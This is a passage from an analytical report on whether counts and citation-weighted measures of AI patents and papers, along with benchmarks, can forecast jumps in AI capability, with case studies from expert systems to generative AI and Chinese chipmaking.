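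The rule flagged 71 topics, and 19 of them (27 percent) tripled, compared with 30 of all 223 topics (13.5 percent). The rule was therefore twice as good as picking at random, but it missed 11 of the 30 topics that tripled. These figures may overstate its accuracy, because Khanbayov and Kurban got the idea for their criteria from five past surges, including those of large language models and of a 3D imaging method that took off in 2024, so they already knew something about the years they were testing. The rule also forecasts the number of papers, not what AI systems can do.

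### The missing study

No published study appears to have tested whether AI patents or papers lead or lag the performance of AI systems. *Forecasting AI Progress*, a 2020 research agenda, asked which indicators are most informative and called for more work on those based on publications.

The closest test uses computing power rather than capability. In *Hyperspherical Semantic Trajectory Analysis*, Bin Ramli (2026) sorted 20,000 preprints and 10,000 US patents into eight topics and counted the preprints on each topic per quarter. He then used Granger's test to check whether growth in any topic helped to forecast growth in the computation used to train the largest AI models. He found no statistically significant evidence that it did. The p-values, which give the probability of a result at least as strong if preprint growth did not help the forecast, ranged from 0.14 for data engineering to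 0.81 for large language models.

This is weak evidence against a lead because the sample is small. It averages fewer than 60 preprints per topic per quarter, and a count of that size varies by about 13 percent by chance alone. The change from one quarter to the next varies by about 18 percent, which would hide a real acceleration of 10 percent. Training computation is also only one contributor to capability.

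The same paper shows how raw totals can mislead. Bin Ramli shifted the quarterly patent counts in time against the preprint counts and found that they matched best when patents led by two and a half to eight years. For large language models, the apparent lead was four and a half years. He attributes these leads to his particular sample. They are also hard to believe because the publication lag hides recent patents, the database he used had an inflated number of preprints for 2026, and an eight-year shift leaves only about ten quarters in which the two series overlap.

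*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* has the data to test whether the counts rose first, but it compares long-run growth instead of timing. Papers and patents have doubled about every ten years, while an index built from thousands of benchmarks has doubled about every two and a half to three. The index therefore rises ten- to sixteen-fold each decade, so a given number of papers can't correspond to a fixed amount of progress, although this depends on how the index is built. Patents have kept pace with the benchmarks since 2012, so they sped up in the same year as deep learning's breakthrough or soon after.

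Without a direct test, the best evidence is what the counts did around each jump.

### Expert systems

In the early 1980s, the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation began using a program called R1 to work out which parts each customer's order needed. R1 was an expert system, built from rules that reproduced the decisions of human specialists. Its success set off a boom. *A brief history of AI* (2021) describes an industry that grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions by the end of the decade, when most large American corporations were using or researching expert systems.

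Expert systems were expensive to maintain and failed on cases that their rules didn't cover. The market for the special computers that ran them collapsed in 1987, and many of the companies closed over the next few years.

Expert systems reached their largest share of machine learning publications after investment in them had peaked. *Innovation and Word Usage Patterns in Machine Learning* (2023) puts that share at 17.4 percent, in the 1990s. Companies were already abandoning expert systems by then, so the high share was a misleading sign of the next advance. Research on how expert systems could explain their decisions fell from the early 1990s, but *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) describes this as following the decline of the systems themselves.

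The collapse could not be predicted from the totals either, since the "AI winters", when funding fell sharply, do not stand out in the long series of papers and patents in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*. Chess programs kept improving through these periods, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, mainly by searching millions of positions per second. In the 1990s, capability rose fastest in a part of AI that had little to do with the popular topic.

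### Deep learning and ImageNet

In the autumn of 2012, a neural network from the University of Toronto won the yearly ImageNet contest, in which each entry had five guesses at what a photograph showed. The network missed the right answer 15.3 percent of the time, and the runner-up 26.2 percent. Within a few years, nearly all the leading work on images and speech used deep learning.

The best evidence that the counts can give early warning comes from WIPO (2019), an earlier study by the UN agency. It dates the boom in AI papers to around 2001 and the upsurge in patent applications to about 12 years later. Papers therefore took off about 11 years before the 2012 ImageNet result, and patents about a year after it.

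Paper counts rose long before the 2012 breakthrough, but probably because of something that affected computer science as a whole, not anything specific to AI. *Do PageRank-based author rankings outperform simple citation counts?* (2015), which tracked papers in the Web of Science database, found the same surge after 2000 in software engineering and the theory of computing as in AI. AI papers in that database reached almost 17,000 in 2006 and then fell sharply, largely because the database stopped including a major series of conference proceedings. An analyst using this standard source in 2010 would therefore have seen AI publications declining two years before the breakthrough.

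Few researchers had worked on deep learning before it won in 2012. In the full report, WIPO quotes Myriam Côté of Mila, the Montreal institute where much of deep learning began, as saying that people had seen the technique as a marginal research topic. Deep learning papers could therefore have had little effect on a total that counts every AI paper equally.

Patents clearly came late. WIPO found that applications mentioning deep learning grew by 175 percent a year between 2013 and 2016, when they reached 2,399. Working backwards:

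2,399 / 2.75³ ≈ 115

In 2013, the year after the 2012 ImageNet result, about 115 patent applications worldwide mentioned deep learning, roughly 1 percent of the 9,567 on machine learning. By 2016 the share was 12 percent. Applications mentioning neural networks, an older and broader term, grew more slowly, by 46 percent a year, to 6,506 in 2016. That growth rate implies there were already about 2,100 in 2013, so some of the growth in deep learning applications could be the same kind of work under a more fashionable name.

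Another dataset shows the same pattern. Leusin, Jindra and Hain (2021), in *An evolutionary view on the emergence of Artificial Intelligence*, used keywords to find 42,971 AI inventions first filed from 1974 to 2018. Of these, 23,983, or 56 percent, were first filed in the last four years of that period. The true share must be higher, because their database was from spring 2019, when most 2018 applications were still confidential.

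Publication counts did rise before patent counts. Kazuyuki Motohashi, an economist at the University of Tokyo, describes in the WIPO report how researchers who had published on AI in public institutions later became inventors at private companies. This pattern could help forecast patents, but it means patents came after both the papers and the breakthrough, too late to help predict it.

### Generative AI in the patent record

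Three of the techniques behind generative AI are large language models, generative adversarial networks (GANs) and diffusion models. A GAN trains two neural networks against each other, one to generate fake images and the other to detect them. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into a picture step by step. GANs were the leading way to make images for several years after 2014, but by the end of 2022 the best image generators were diffusion models, and ChatGPT had made language models famous.

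WIPO sorted generative AI patent families by technique, using their titles, abstracts and claims:

| Technique | Published in 2023 (mostly filed mid-2021 to mid-2022) | Published in 2025 (mostly filed mid-2023 to mid-2024) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GANs | 2,370 | 5,245 | 2.2-fold |
| Large language models | 881 | Over 14,100 | 16-fold |
| Diffusion models | 441 | Nearly 4,000 | 9-fold |
| Variational autoencoders | 562 | Over 2,370 | 4-fold |
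| Autoregressive models | 126 | 557 | 4-fold |

Among patent families published in 2023, GANs outnumbered large language models by 2.7 to one. Among those published in 2025, the ratio was reversed. Because of the 18-month publication lag, inventors had filed most of the first group before ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and most of the second group afterwards. Filing counts therefore pointed to the wrong technique just before the largest jump in public awareness of AI. They also did so within image generation, where GANs had more than five times as many families as diffusion models.

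Labeling may explain part of this. The five techniques account for at most 4,380 of the roughly 14,000 generative AI patent families published in 2023, about 31 percent, but up to 69 percent in 2025. The rest describe a use without naming a type of model. Before ChatGPT, a drafter had little reason to write "large language model" on an application for a program that wrote text. WIPO counts about 3,400 families in 2023 that worked with text, nearly four times the number it labels as language models. So the table probably understates early work on language. It still shows what an analyst would have seen, and she could not have corrected the labels without knowing which words would matter later.

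GAN filings more than doubled after GANs had stopped being the leading technique. WIPO notes that GANs are still useful for sharpening images and producing artificial training data. Patents on these uses reflect the spread of an old method.

The strongest evidence that patent counts led AI capability is their steady growth beforehand. The number of generative AI patent families published each year grew by an average of about 45 percent a year from 2017 to 2023, a ninefold increase. An investor who noticed the trend in 2021 and concluded that generative AI would become important would have been right.

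Some of that growth reflects growth in AI patenting as a whole. Generative AI made up 4.2 percent of AI patent families in 2017 and 6.1 percent in 2023. Combined with generative AI's growth of 45 percent a year, these shares imply that all AI patenting grew by roughly 36 percent a year. Generative AI grew faster than the rest, but not by a wide margin. A constant growth rate also can't be used to date a breakthrough, because 45 percent a year fits one in 2019, 2022 or 2026 equally well.

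A useful warning would have been a rise in the growth rate before ChatGPT. Generative AI families instead grew by about 35 percent in 2024, to 18,862. That is below the earlier average, and most of these applications date from the months on either side of ChatGPT's release. Then the number doubled to 37,808 in 2025. Without SoftBank's mass filing, it would have risen by about 85 percent. If the old trend had simply continued from 2023, the total would have reached:

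14,000 × 1.45² ≈ 29,400

The surge above the trend therefore consists mainly of applications filed well after ChatGPT's public release. WIPO correctly predicted in 2024 that patents would surge once the publication lag had passed, but it was using capability to forecast patents, and users of the counts hope to do the reverse. On 14 July 2026, more than three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, WIPO published the figures that showed language models in the lead.

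### Did papers do better?

Papers registered the change sooner. Khanbayov and Kurban's five conferences cover general machine learning, language and computer vision:

| Year | All papers | On language models | On diffusion models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 8,733 | Under 340 (under 4%) | 128 (1.5%) |
| 2023 | 12,121 | 944 (8%) | 757 (6%) |
| 2025 | 19,800 | 3,720 (19%) | 2,101 (11%) |

Language model papers nearly tripled in 2023, while the patents published that year had mostly been filed before ChatGPT came out. The papers were probably not all a reaction to ChatGPT, because much of the work must have been under way when it was released. Submissions to ICLR, the first of the 2023 conferences, were due by September 2022, and those to ACL, the main conference on language, by January 2023. The number of papers on this topic was roughly a coincident indicator of the chatbot boom.

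The counts look worse as a leading indicator when compared with the technical advance that made the boom possible. In May 2020, OpenAI described GPT-3, which could do many language tasks from a few examples. For the next two and a half years, the five conferences together accepted fewer than 340 language model papers a year. The surge came three years after GPT-3.

Diffusion papers came sooner, but they also followed the advance. In 2020, Ho and colleagues published the paper that made the method practical. The number of conference papers on diffusion was close to zero before 2021 and surged in 2023, the year after the public started using diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion.

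The result is even clearer for the total number of papers at these conferences, which grew most slowly just before ChatGPT and faster afterwards. ACL's count nearly doubled between 2022 and 2023 and then fell, which could distort the trend. Growth at the other four conferences slowed from 41 percent in 2018 to 18 percent in both 2021 and 2022, then rose to 27 percent in 2023, 29 percent in 2024 and 31 percent in 2025. With ACL included, the slowest year is still 2022, at 11 percent.

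Journal papers are the main evidence that counts rose before a jump in capability. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) found that the number of AI journal papers grew by 19.6 percent in 2019 and by 34.5 percent in 2020, two years before ChatGPT. AI's share of all publications also rose much faster than usual, so the increase was not just part of a general rise in publishing. Some of the extra papers may have been about the pandemic, such as those on programs for reading lung scans, but probably not all of them.

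Conference growth slowed in that same year, from about 50 percent to 17 percent. A forecaster at the start of 2021 would have seen journal growth pointing to a jump and conference growth pointing to a slowdown, and choosing the journals is easy only in hindsight.

### A slow year for the totals

AI papers grew by 6.3 percent in 2024 and AI patent grants by 8.2 percent, according to Stanford HAI. Both rates were below their earlier averages, which were about 9 percent a year for papers since 2013 and about 29 percent a year for grants since 2010, based on the yearly totals. Grants had grown by nearly 30 percent in 2023.

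Although the totals grew slowly, AI capability did not slow down. OpenAI tested o1, released that September, on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad. It solved 83 percent of the problems, compared with 13 percent for GPT-4o, which the company had released four months earlier. Capability kept rising in 2025. The Next Web (2026), reporting on Stanford HAI's latest index, says that the best results on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real bugs in software, rose from 60 percent to nearly 100 percent in a single year.

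The patents granted were for older inventions, as usual, and the busiest areas grew faster than the totals. Generative AI papers rose sharply to about 34,000, or 13 percent of all AI papers, and the five conferences accepted 19 percent more papers than in 2023. A forecaster could have found growth of 6 to 35 percent for that year, depending on which type of document she counted.

### Reasoning models and agents

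Counts for the newest techniques are still incomplete, but so far they follow the earlier pattern. Khanbayov and Kurban found 47 conference papers with the keyword "reasoning" in 2024 and 216 in 2025. Papers on agents rose from one in 2023 to 12 in 2024 and 51 in 2025. The big increases came in the year after o1 was released.

The keyword counts show no reasoning papers for 2023, which can't be right. OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* appeared as a preprint that May, and researchers had been writing about getting models to reason in steps since early 2022. The method picks a few keywords per paper, and early papers on a topic often use other words for it. So some of the jump came from researchers settling on a name for the topic, and research on reasoning preceded o1 even though the counts did not show it.

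The counts for reinforcement learning, the reward-based training behind DeepSeek's R1, are harder to interpret. Papers on it rose every year, from about 138 in 2017 to about 1,202 in 2025. The research that produced reasoning models had clearly been building up for years. But growth did not suddenly speed up before o1, and it picked up only in 2024 and 2025.

On patents, WIPO says only that reasoning models and agents are beginning to appear in filings. Its data run to the end of 2025, so they mostly cover applications filed up to the middle of 2024, a few months before o1. If a wave of filings on reasoning had come a year before o1, most of it would already be public and WIPO would have seen it. Applications filed after o1's release only began to be published in the spring of 2026.

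Khanbayov and Kurban also applied their rule to the 2025 data and flagged 126 topics, about 34 of which should triple if the earlier hit rate holds. They include reasoning and agents among the topics to watch from 2026 to 2028, but reasoning models had already been on sale for more than a year by 2026.

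## Can patents and papers predict progress if they are read and weighted, not just counted?

Trajtenberg found that patents on CT scanners tracked the scanners' social value much more closely when he weighted each patent by its citations, so weighting might also make patents useful for forecasting how fast a technology will improve. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have worked on this for over a decade and have tested their method against measured performance.

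### What the patents of a fast-improving technology have in common

The MIT group measures a technology in units that matter to its buyers, such as watts per dollar for solar panels. Performance usually grows exponentially:

q(t) = q(0) × e^(kt)

The constant k is the improvement rate. At k = 0.1, performance doubles in about seven years, and at k = 0.7 it doubles every year.

Benson and Magee (2015), in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, compared k for 28 technologies, from milling machines to genome sequencing, with ten features of their US patents from 1976 to 2013. Five of the ten are shown here:

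| Feature of a technology's patents | Correlation with k | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Number of patents | 0.33 | 0.085 |
| Share of references that are to scientific work | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Average citations received | 0.48 | 0.009 |
| Average age of the patents they cite | −0.59 | 0.001 |
| Average citations received within three years | 0.76 | 0.0000026 |

The improvement rate was strongly related to citations within three years, but not reliably related to the number of patents, which ranged from 154 to 149,491. Testing ten features on 28 technologies may produce a relation by chance, but the p-value for citations is small enough to remain significant after any reasonable correction for multiple tests. The correlation also changed little when Benson and Magee recalculated it on 20 random halves of the sample.

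### Position in the citation network

Citation counts ignore whether later patents built on the citing patents. In *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data* (2020), Triulzi, Alstott and Magee used a measure called centrality, the number of citation chains that pass through a patent. If five chains of earlier inventions lead into a patent and 40 chains of later ones lead out of it, its centrality is 5 × 40 = 200.

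Some patents have a high centrality only because they are old or belong to a field that cites heavily. To correct for this, the researchers shuffled the citations 1,000 times, keeping the number between each pair of fields and years the same, and measured how far each patent's real centrality exceeded its centrality in the shuffled networks. They then ranked each patent by this difference against others granted in the same year, on a scale from 0 to 1.

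No later patent cites a brand-new one, so its own centrality tells us nothing yet. The researchers therefore used the average rank of the patents that it cites, which anyone can calculate on the day it appears. This removes the wait for citations, though not the wait for the patent. If c is the average of these ranks across all of a technology's patents, then:

k = correction × e^(6.22c − 4.97)

The statistical correction raises the estimates by 11 to 17 percent. The estimated improvement rate, k, is about 0.17 for a technology with a position of c = 0.50 and about 0.44 for one with c = 0.65, so a modest difference in position implies improvement about two and a half times as fast.

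### How good are the estimates?

Centrality accounted for 64 percent of the variance in improvement rates among 30 technologies. Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains*, published the measured and estimated rates side by side, including these:

| Technology | Measured k | k estimated from patents |
|---|---|---|
| Optical telecommunications | 0.651 | 0.375 |
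| Memory chips | 0.432 | 0.454 |
| Processor chips | 0.363 | 0.436 |
| Electronic computation (calculations per second) | 0.330 | 1.020 |
| Genome sequencing | 0.293 | 0.124 |
| Solar panels | 0.095 | 0.161 |
| Combustion engines | 0.057 | 0.124 |

The estimate is within a factor of two of the measured rate for 21 of the 30 technologies. Guessing 0.15 for all of them, which is about the typical rate, would come that close for 13. The patents clearly contain information about the speed of improvement, but the estimates are far from precise. The one for electronic computation is three times too high.

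This comparison favours the method, because the researchers had fitted the formula to the same 30 technologies. In a stricter test, repeated for each year up to 2015, they used only the patents granted by then, fitted the formula to 15 technologies chosen at random and estimated the rates of the other 15. Centrality was the most reliable of the predictors they tried.

That fairly tests the formula on unfamiliar technologies, but it is weak evidence that the formula can predict the future. The improvement rates it had to match came from complete performance records, some of which ended long before the patent data did. The record for photolithography, the process that prints circuits onto chips, stops in 1986, so an estimate from patents up to 1995 covered improvements that had already happened. *New method uses patent data to estimate a technology's future rate* (2015) describes the work behind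 the group's forecasts for 11 emerging technologies over the following ten years. That period is over, so comparing the forecasts with what happened would be a better test.

Even if the forecasts prove accurate, they could not give a date for a jump in performance, because the formula assumes that each technology improves at a constant rate. It can still help predict which technology will improve fastest.

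### Extending the formula to software and AI

Anuraag Singh, Triulzi and Magee then applied the method to almost the entire US patent system. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) divides the patents into 1,757 technologies and finds that the number of patents in a technology explains only about 2 percent of the variation in estimated improvement rates. According to MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change*, the estimates range from 2 percent a year for hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 216 percent for systems that exchange information through several channels. Most of the technologies with higher estimated rates than computer chips are based on software and algorithms.

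The conclusion about software is plausible, but the rates are extrapolations. None of the 30 technologies behind the formula was software, because few people had measured software's performance over long periods. The fastest of the 30 improved at a rate of 0.65, less than a third of the top estimate. Electronic computation is the nearest thing to a test case because it had the most central patents of the 30. It improved at a third of its estimated rate. The researchers have also founded a company to sell the forecasts, which is another reason for outsiders to check them.

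Rezazadegan, Sharifzadeh and Magee (2024) applied the formula to AI in *Quantifying the progress of artificial intelligence subdomains using the patent citation network*, using 19,978 US patents and data up to September 2020. Among the uses of AI, natural language generation was the fastest, with a k of 1.96, which means doubling about every four months. Computer vision had a k of 0.47. The same calculation done in 2020 would have picked out text generation two years before ChatGPT, when GANs still led in patent totals. This is a success for weighting, although the study was published 17 months after ChatGPT came out.

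The formula was badly wrong about AI techniques. It rated deep learning below average. It rated rule-based machine learning, in which a program finds many small rules that each describe part of the data, the fastest at 0.92. Even logic programming, one of the oldest approaches, got 0.73. Rezazadegan and colleagues gave reasons to expect deep learning to slow down, such as its heavy use of computing power and energy. Since then, deep learning has produced every leading language model.

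Part of the error probably comes from taking an average. Imagine two techniques that each have 100 important patents with an average rank of 0.70. Companies then file 900 routine applications that use the second technique, with an average rank of 0.45:

(100 × 0.70 + 900 × 0.45) / 1,000 = 0.475

By the formula, the popular technique now appears to improve only a quarter as fast as the unpopular one, even though their important patents are equally good. This may well have happened with deep learning, which had far more patents than rule-based learning but a smaller share of highly central ones.

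Rezazadegan and colleagues could not check the AI estimates directly, because no agreed measure of performance covers every AI method. They cite the recent increase in work on generative AI as support for its high estimated rate. But they also warn that activity is different from progress. Their example is MRI scanners, which had fewer patents than wind turbines (1,769 versus 2,493) but improved about five times as fast.

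### Finding breakthroughs in the text

Citation networks depend on people listing the right references, and according to the American Economic Association, the US patent office began recording citations consistently only after 1947. Kelly and colleagues compared the text of patents instead, which let them extend their analysis back to 1840.

They treated each patent as a list of words and gave extra weight to words that had been rare in earlier patents. They then calculated how much the lists overlapped. A patent's importance is:

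similarity to patents of the next ten years / similarity to patents of the previous five years

A patent's score is its similarity to later work divided by its similarity to earlier work. A patent with a similarity of 40 to later work and 10 to earlier work scores 4, while a routine patent with 50 for both scores 1. After adjusting for differences between years, the researchers classed the top tenth of patents as breakthroughs.

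Kelly and colleagues' index matches the history of technology well. Electricity and transport account for its wave of breakthroughs in the 1880s, chemicals and electricity for the wave in the 1920s and 1930s, and computers and communications for the one after 1980. The index also strongly predicts productivity.

A forecaster could not have used the score at the time, because its numerator depends on ten years of later patents. Google filed its regular US application for the transformer in June 2018. Calculating that patent's full score requires the applications filed up to June 2028, the last of which will become public around the end of 2029. Similarly, an index of breakthroughs in 1990 may predict productivity in 1995, but an analyst can complete it only after 2000.

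The fraction's denominator is available immediately, but by itself it shows only that a patent is unusual. A patent can be unusual because it is brilliant or because nobody else thought the idea worth pursuing.

The results also depend on the software used to compare patents. *Patent Text and Long-Run Innovation Dynamics* (2024) checks several measures of patent similarity against the judgments of human readers, and finds that modern language models agree with people much better than older word-counting methods do. The best of these methods shows that patents from the same period have become less alike over time, but some of the others show no clear trend or the opposite one.

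Mariani, Medo and Lafond (2018) found in *Early identification of important patents through network centrality* that adjusting a patent's centrality for its age picked out significant patents earlier than citation counts did. They also found that patents gather citations much more slowly than papers, which makes important patents harder to spot early.

Other researchers predict citations instead of waiting for them to accumulate. *Dynamic technology impact analysis* (Seol, Choi and colleagues, 2024) does this for 10,851 battery patents, using 44 features known at registration. The most useful feature was the number of references to scientific work. In Benson and Magee's data, the share of such references had no clear relation to how fast a technology improved. The two studies measured the references differently, but the contrast suggests that a method can predict citations well without predicting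 performance well.

### Forecasting research topics

Papers offer more to read than patents, and they appear sooner. Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting the Future of AI with AI*, turned 143,000 AI preprints into a network of 64,719 concepts, linking two concepts whenever a title or abstract mentioned both. In a competition they ran in 2021, entrants used the network as it stood in 2017 to predict which unlinked concepts researchers would combine by 2020, according to *A Method to Predict Semantic Relations on Artificial Intelligence Papers* (2022), which describes one of the entries.

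The organisers scored each entry by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a pair that became linked above one that did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect forecast gives 1. In the wider tests that followed, the best methods reached 0.93, and over 0.99 for pairs that went on to appear together in at least three papers.

Simple rules did nearly as well as machine learning. One adds up the links the two concepts already have, and it beat some of the machine learning methods. Another counts the concepts already linked to both, and it consistently scored close to the best machine learning methods. Both rules work because researchers tend to combine popular subjects with each other.

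An AUC of 0.93 is also less useful than it sounds when the event is rare. Only 1 to 3 percent of the pairs became linked. A method with that score might catch 85 percent of the true links while wrongly flagging 15 percent of the other pairs. Out of 10,000 pairs, 200 of which become linked, it would flag:

0.85 × 200 + 0.15 × 9,800 = 170 + 1,470 = 1,640

Only about one in ten of the flagged pairs would be right. That is five times better than picking at random, but a research manager would still have a long list to check.

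Krenn and colleagues acknowledge two bigger limits. The method predicts whether researchers will combine two concepts, but not whether the combination will be important. It also works only with concepts that already exist. A network from before June 2017 had no node for the transformer architecture, so no ranking of pairs could have included it. Xuemei Gu and Krenn later addressed the first limit by predicting which new pairs would attract many citations, with an AUC above 0.9 in most tests.

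US intelligence agencies wanted forecasts of this kind before AI researchers did. In 2011 their research arm, IARPA, started a programme called FUSE (Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition) to develop software that reads papers and patents and flags emerging technologies. One of its teams, led by the computer scientist Kathleen McKeown at Columbia University, tried to predict which technical terms would become prominent. The team reported in 2016 that the full text of 3.8 million articles was more useful for this than basic records, such as authors and citations, for 48 million articles.

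In 2020 Richard Klavans, Kevin Boyack and Dewey Murdick, who had managed FUSE, published a method for predicting which small research communities would grow exceptionally fast over the next three years. They grouped papers by citation links and combined several signs of momentum. Their forecasts beat the programme's targets in six of nine major fields of science and in ten of 11 computing disciplines. This is good evidence that research growth is partly predictable. But they forecast only growth in papers, as Khanbayov and Kurban did for topics at AI conferences.

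It is also easier to make a forecast look good when its topic already exists. *Prediction of Emerging Technologies* (2012) groups patents by the fields that cite them, and its backtest "predicted" a field that the US patent office later made into a separate class. But the researchers already knew the outcome, and one success doesn't show how many other groups would have been false alarms.

The work closest to predicting capability uses language models. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested whether a model could predict which of two methods had scored higher on benchmarks, using 1,585 pairs from AI papers published after the model's training data ended. GPT-4.1, further trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and given a tool for finding related papers, was right 77 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent. OpenAI's o3, without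 that training, did no better than chance. On pairs from language research, the trained system scored 64.4 percent and human experts 48.9 percent.

Published papers leave out most of the ideas that failed, so the system was also tested on experiments from an unfinished project, where it scored 63.6 percent. That score is probably closer to what a forecaster would get. The system would help a laboratory choose which experiment to run first, but that is a long way from predicting how good the best systems will be next year.

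### Which jobs did AI patents point to?

The economist Michael Webb used the text of patents to forecast which jobs AI could affect. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market* (2020), he selected AI patents by keyword and extracted pairs of verbs and nouns from their titles, such as "diagnose" and "disease". He then searched for these pairs in the US government's descriptions of each occupation's tasks. He gave high scores to occupations whose tasks were described in many AI patents.

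Webb first checked the method on older technologies. Between 1980 and 2010, occupations whose tasks matched robot and software patents lost jobs and pay relative to other occupations. For AI, he found that exposure was highest in well-paid work, near the top tenth of wages. Clinical laboratory technicians, chemical engineers and power plant operators were among the most exposed, and college teachers and performers among the least.

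Data on actual use are only partly consistent with this. In February 2025 Anthropic published an analysis of millions of conversations with its AI system, Claude. About 37 percent involved tasks that programmers and mathematicians do, 10 percent involved the arts and media, including writing, and 9 percent involved education. Use was highest in fairly well-paid occupations and lower at both ends of the pay scale.

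Webb was therefore right that AI would reach educated workers, whereas robots had mostly affected manual ones, but he often identified the wrong jobs. The patents he used came mainly from the 2010s, when companies used AI to detect, monitor and predict things. A patent on spotting faults in a turbine, for example, matches the work of a plant operator. Few patents of that time described a program that could write an essay or debug code.

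The comparison is a little unfair to Webb, since chatbot conversations don't include AI built into laboratory equipment or control rooms, which his scores may describe better. But someone who used his scores in 2020 to decide which workers would encounter AI first would have overlooked teachers and writers.

### Papers as a measure of effort

Economists who study research productivity use paper and researcher counts for a different purpose, as a measure of how much work goes into progress. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Webb, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), defined:

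research productivity = rate of improvement / research effort

The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for decades. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates that keeping up that pace took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so each researcher contributed about one-eighteenth as much. For research on particular diseases, it measures effort by the number of scientific papers and compares that with the years of life patients gained.

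Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho applied similar reasoning to software in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). If A is the efficiency of a program, meaning how much it achieves with a given amount of computing, and I is research effort, then:

growth rate of A = constant × I^λ / A^β

A λ below 1 means researchers duplicate some of each other's work, and a β above 0 means improvements become harder to find. If effort grows steadily, the growth rate of A eventually settles at λ/β times the growth rate of effort. With a ratio of 1.4, increasing effort by 10 percent a year would raise efficiency by about 14 percent a year. Estimates of the ratio were below 1 for the chess program Stockfish and above 1 for computer vision, with wide margins of error.

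A paper count can serve as the measure of effort in a model that treats progress as research effort multiplied by research productivity. To forecast progress, an analyst must also know how effort and productivity will change, which the count doesn't show. Inflated counts also distort the productivity estimate. Stanford HAI's total of AI papers rose about 2.5-fold between 2013 and 2024. If effort had grown as much and AI had improved at a constant rate, research productivity would have fallen by 60 percent. If writing tools had instead raised output per author by a third, effort would have grown only 1.9-fold, and productivity would have fallen by 47 percent.

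Other researchers put papers on the opposite side of the equation. In the model behind *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, computing (K) and the number of people in relevant computing jobs (L) are the inputs, and papers and patents are outputs, like benchmark scores:

output = A × K^0.2 × L^0.8

The exponents come from the budgets of research organisations, which spend about 80 percent of their money on staff. Computing that doubles every two years grows 32-fold in a decade, and 32^0.2 = 2, so output would double in ten years with the same number of people. That is close to the long-run growth of papers and patents.

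The model fits patents (R-squared 0.93) and papers (0.88) better than it fits an index of AI benchmarks (0.73). In the last decade covered, papers and patents mostly fell short of the model's predictions, while AI performance tended to exceed them. A forecaster who had used the growth of papers to predict the growth of capability would have underestimated it.

### Reading a few patents closely

A reader who knows what to look for can learn more from a single document than from any index. The clearest recent examples come from Chinese chipmaking. US export controls and Dutch licensing rules keep Chinese companies from buying extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them. Many analysts thought this would hold China at roughly the 7-nanometre generation of chips, several years behind the leaders.

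In March 2024 Bloomberg reported on a Huawei patent application for making chips by self-aligned quadruple patterning. This method uses older machines and repeats coating and etching to turn each printed line into four finer ones. SiCarrier, a state-backed toolmaker that works with Huawei, had received a patent on a similar process a few months earlier. Specialists who read the documents concluded that Huawei and its partners meant to reach the 5-nanometre generation without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography.

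In December 2025, 21 months later, the research firm TechInsights took apart a new Huawei phone and found that SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, had made the main chip without EUV, using a process denser than its 7-nanometre one. The chip was still less dense than the 5-nanometre chips that manufacturers in other countries sell. The patents had correctly indicated the manufacturing method and roughly how dense the chips would be, but not how many would work or what they would cost.

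Patents on EUV were much less informative. Huawei and the toolmaker SMEE both had EUV patent applications published by late 2024, but readers could not tell from them whether either company had a working machine. In December 2025 Reuters reported, citing people familiar with the project, that a team including former ASML engineers had secretly finished a prototype in Shenzhen early that year, but that the machine had not yet made a working chip.

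Patents on quadruple patterning were easier to interpret because the obstacle was well known. Intel had already used the method, there were few other ways around the export controls, and only a handful of Chinese companies could attempt it. A patent on that step from one of those companies was therefore strong evidence that it planned to use the method.

AI has a similar case involving a paper. In February 2024, DeepSeek published a preprint on a small mathematics model that introduced GRPO, a way to train models by rewarding correct answers with less computing power than earlier methods needed. DeepSeek used GRPO to train R1, which it released eleven months later. The preprint was one of hundreds on reinforcement learning that year, so no count would have singled it out. But after OpenAI released o1 in September and said that it had relied on reinforcement learning, someone who had read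 the preprint had good reason to list DeepSeek among the companies that could follow, four months before R1 appeared.

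## Do benchmarks, computing power and spending give earlier warning?

Instead of counting patents and papers, a forecaster could track how well AI systems perform, how many chips their developers own, or how much companies are spending. The same tests apply to these measures. To be better indicators, they must change before capability does, continue to do so in new data, become public promptly and be hard to inflate.

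### Benchmark scores arrive with the models

Benchmark scores measure capability directly, and developers usually publish them on the day they release a model. But a model must exist before anyone can score it, so benchmarks are coincident indicators, or slightly lagging ones when a company has kept a model private for months.

Benchmarks also become less useful as scores approach the maximum. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its hardest set of mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best score was about 5 percent. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Tier 4 scores now have little room left to rise, however quickly AI improves at mathematics.

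ARC-AGI-3 may not be a useful benchmark for much longer. It consists of small interactive environments whose rules the player has to work out. At its launch in March 2026, people could solve all of them, while the best AI models scored under 1 percent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on one adapted for OpenAI's models. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the standard setup, so which model looks better depends on the setup.

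Stanford HAI cites a review that found invalid question rates from 2 percent to 42 percent in the tests it examined. The highest rate was in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The chart labels these figures "Precision@50", which usually means the share among the 50 questions that a screening method found most suspicious. If so, the rate across each whole test is probably lower.

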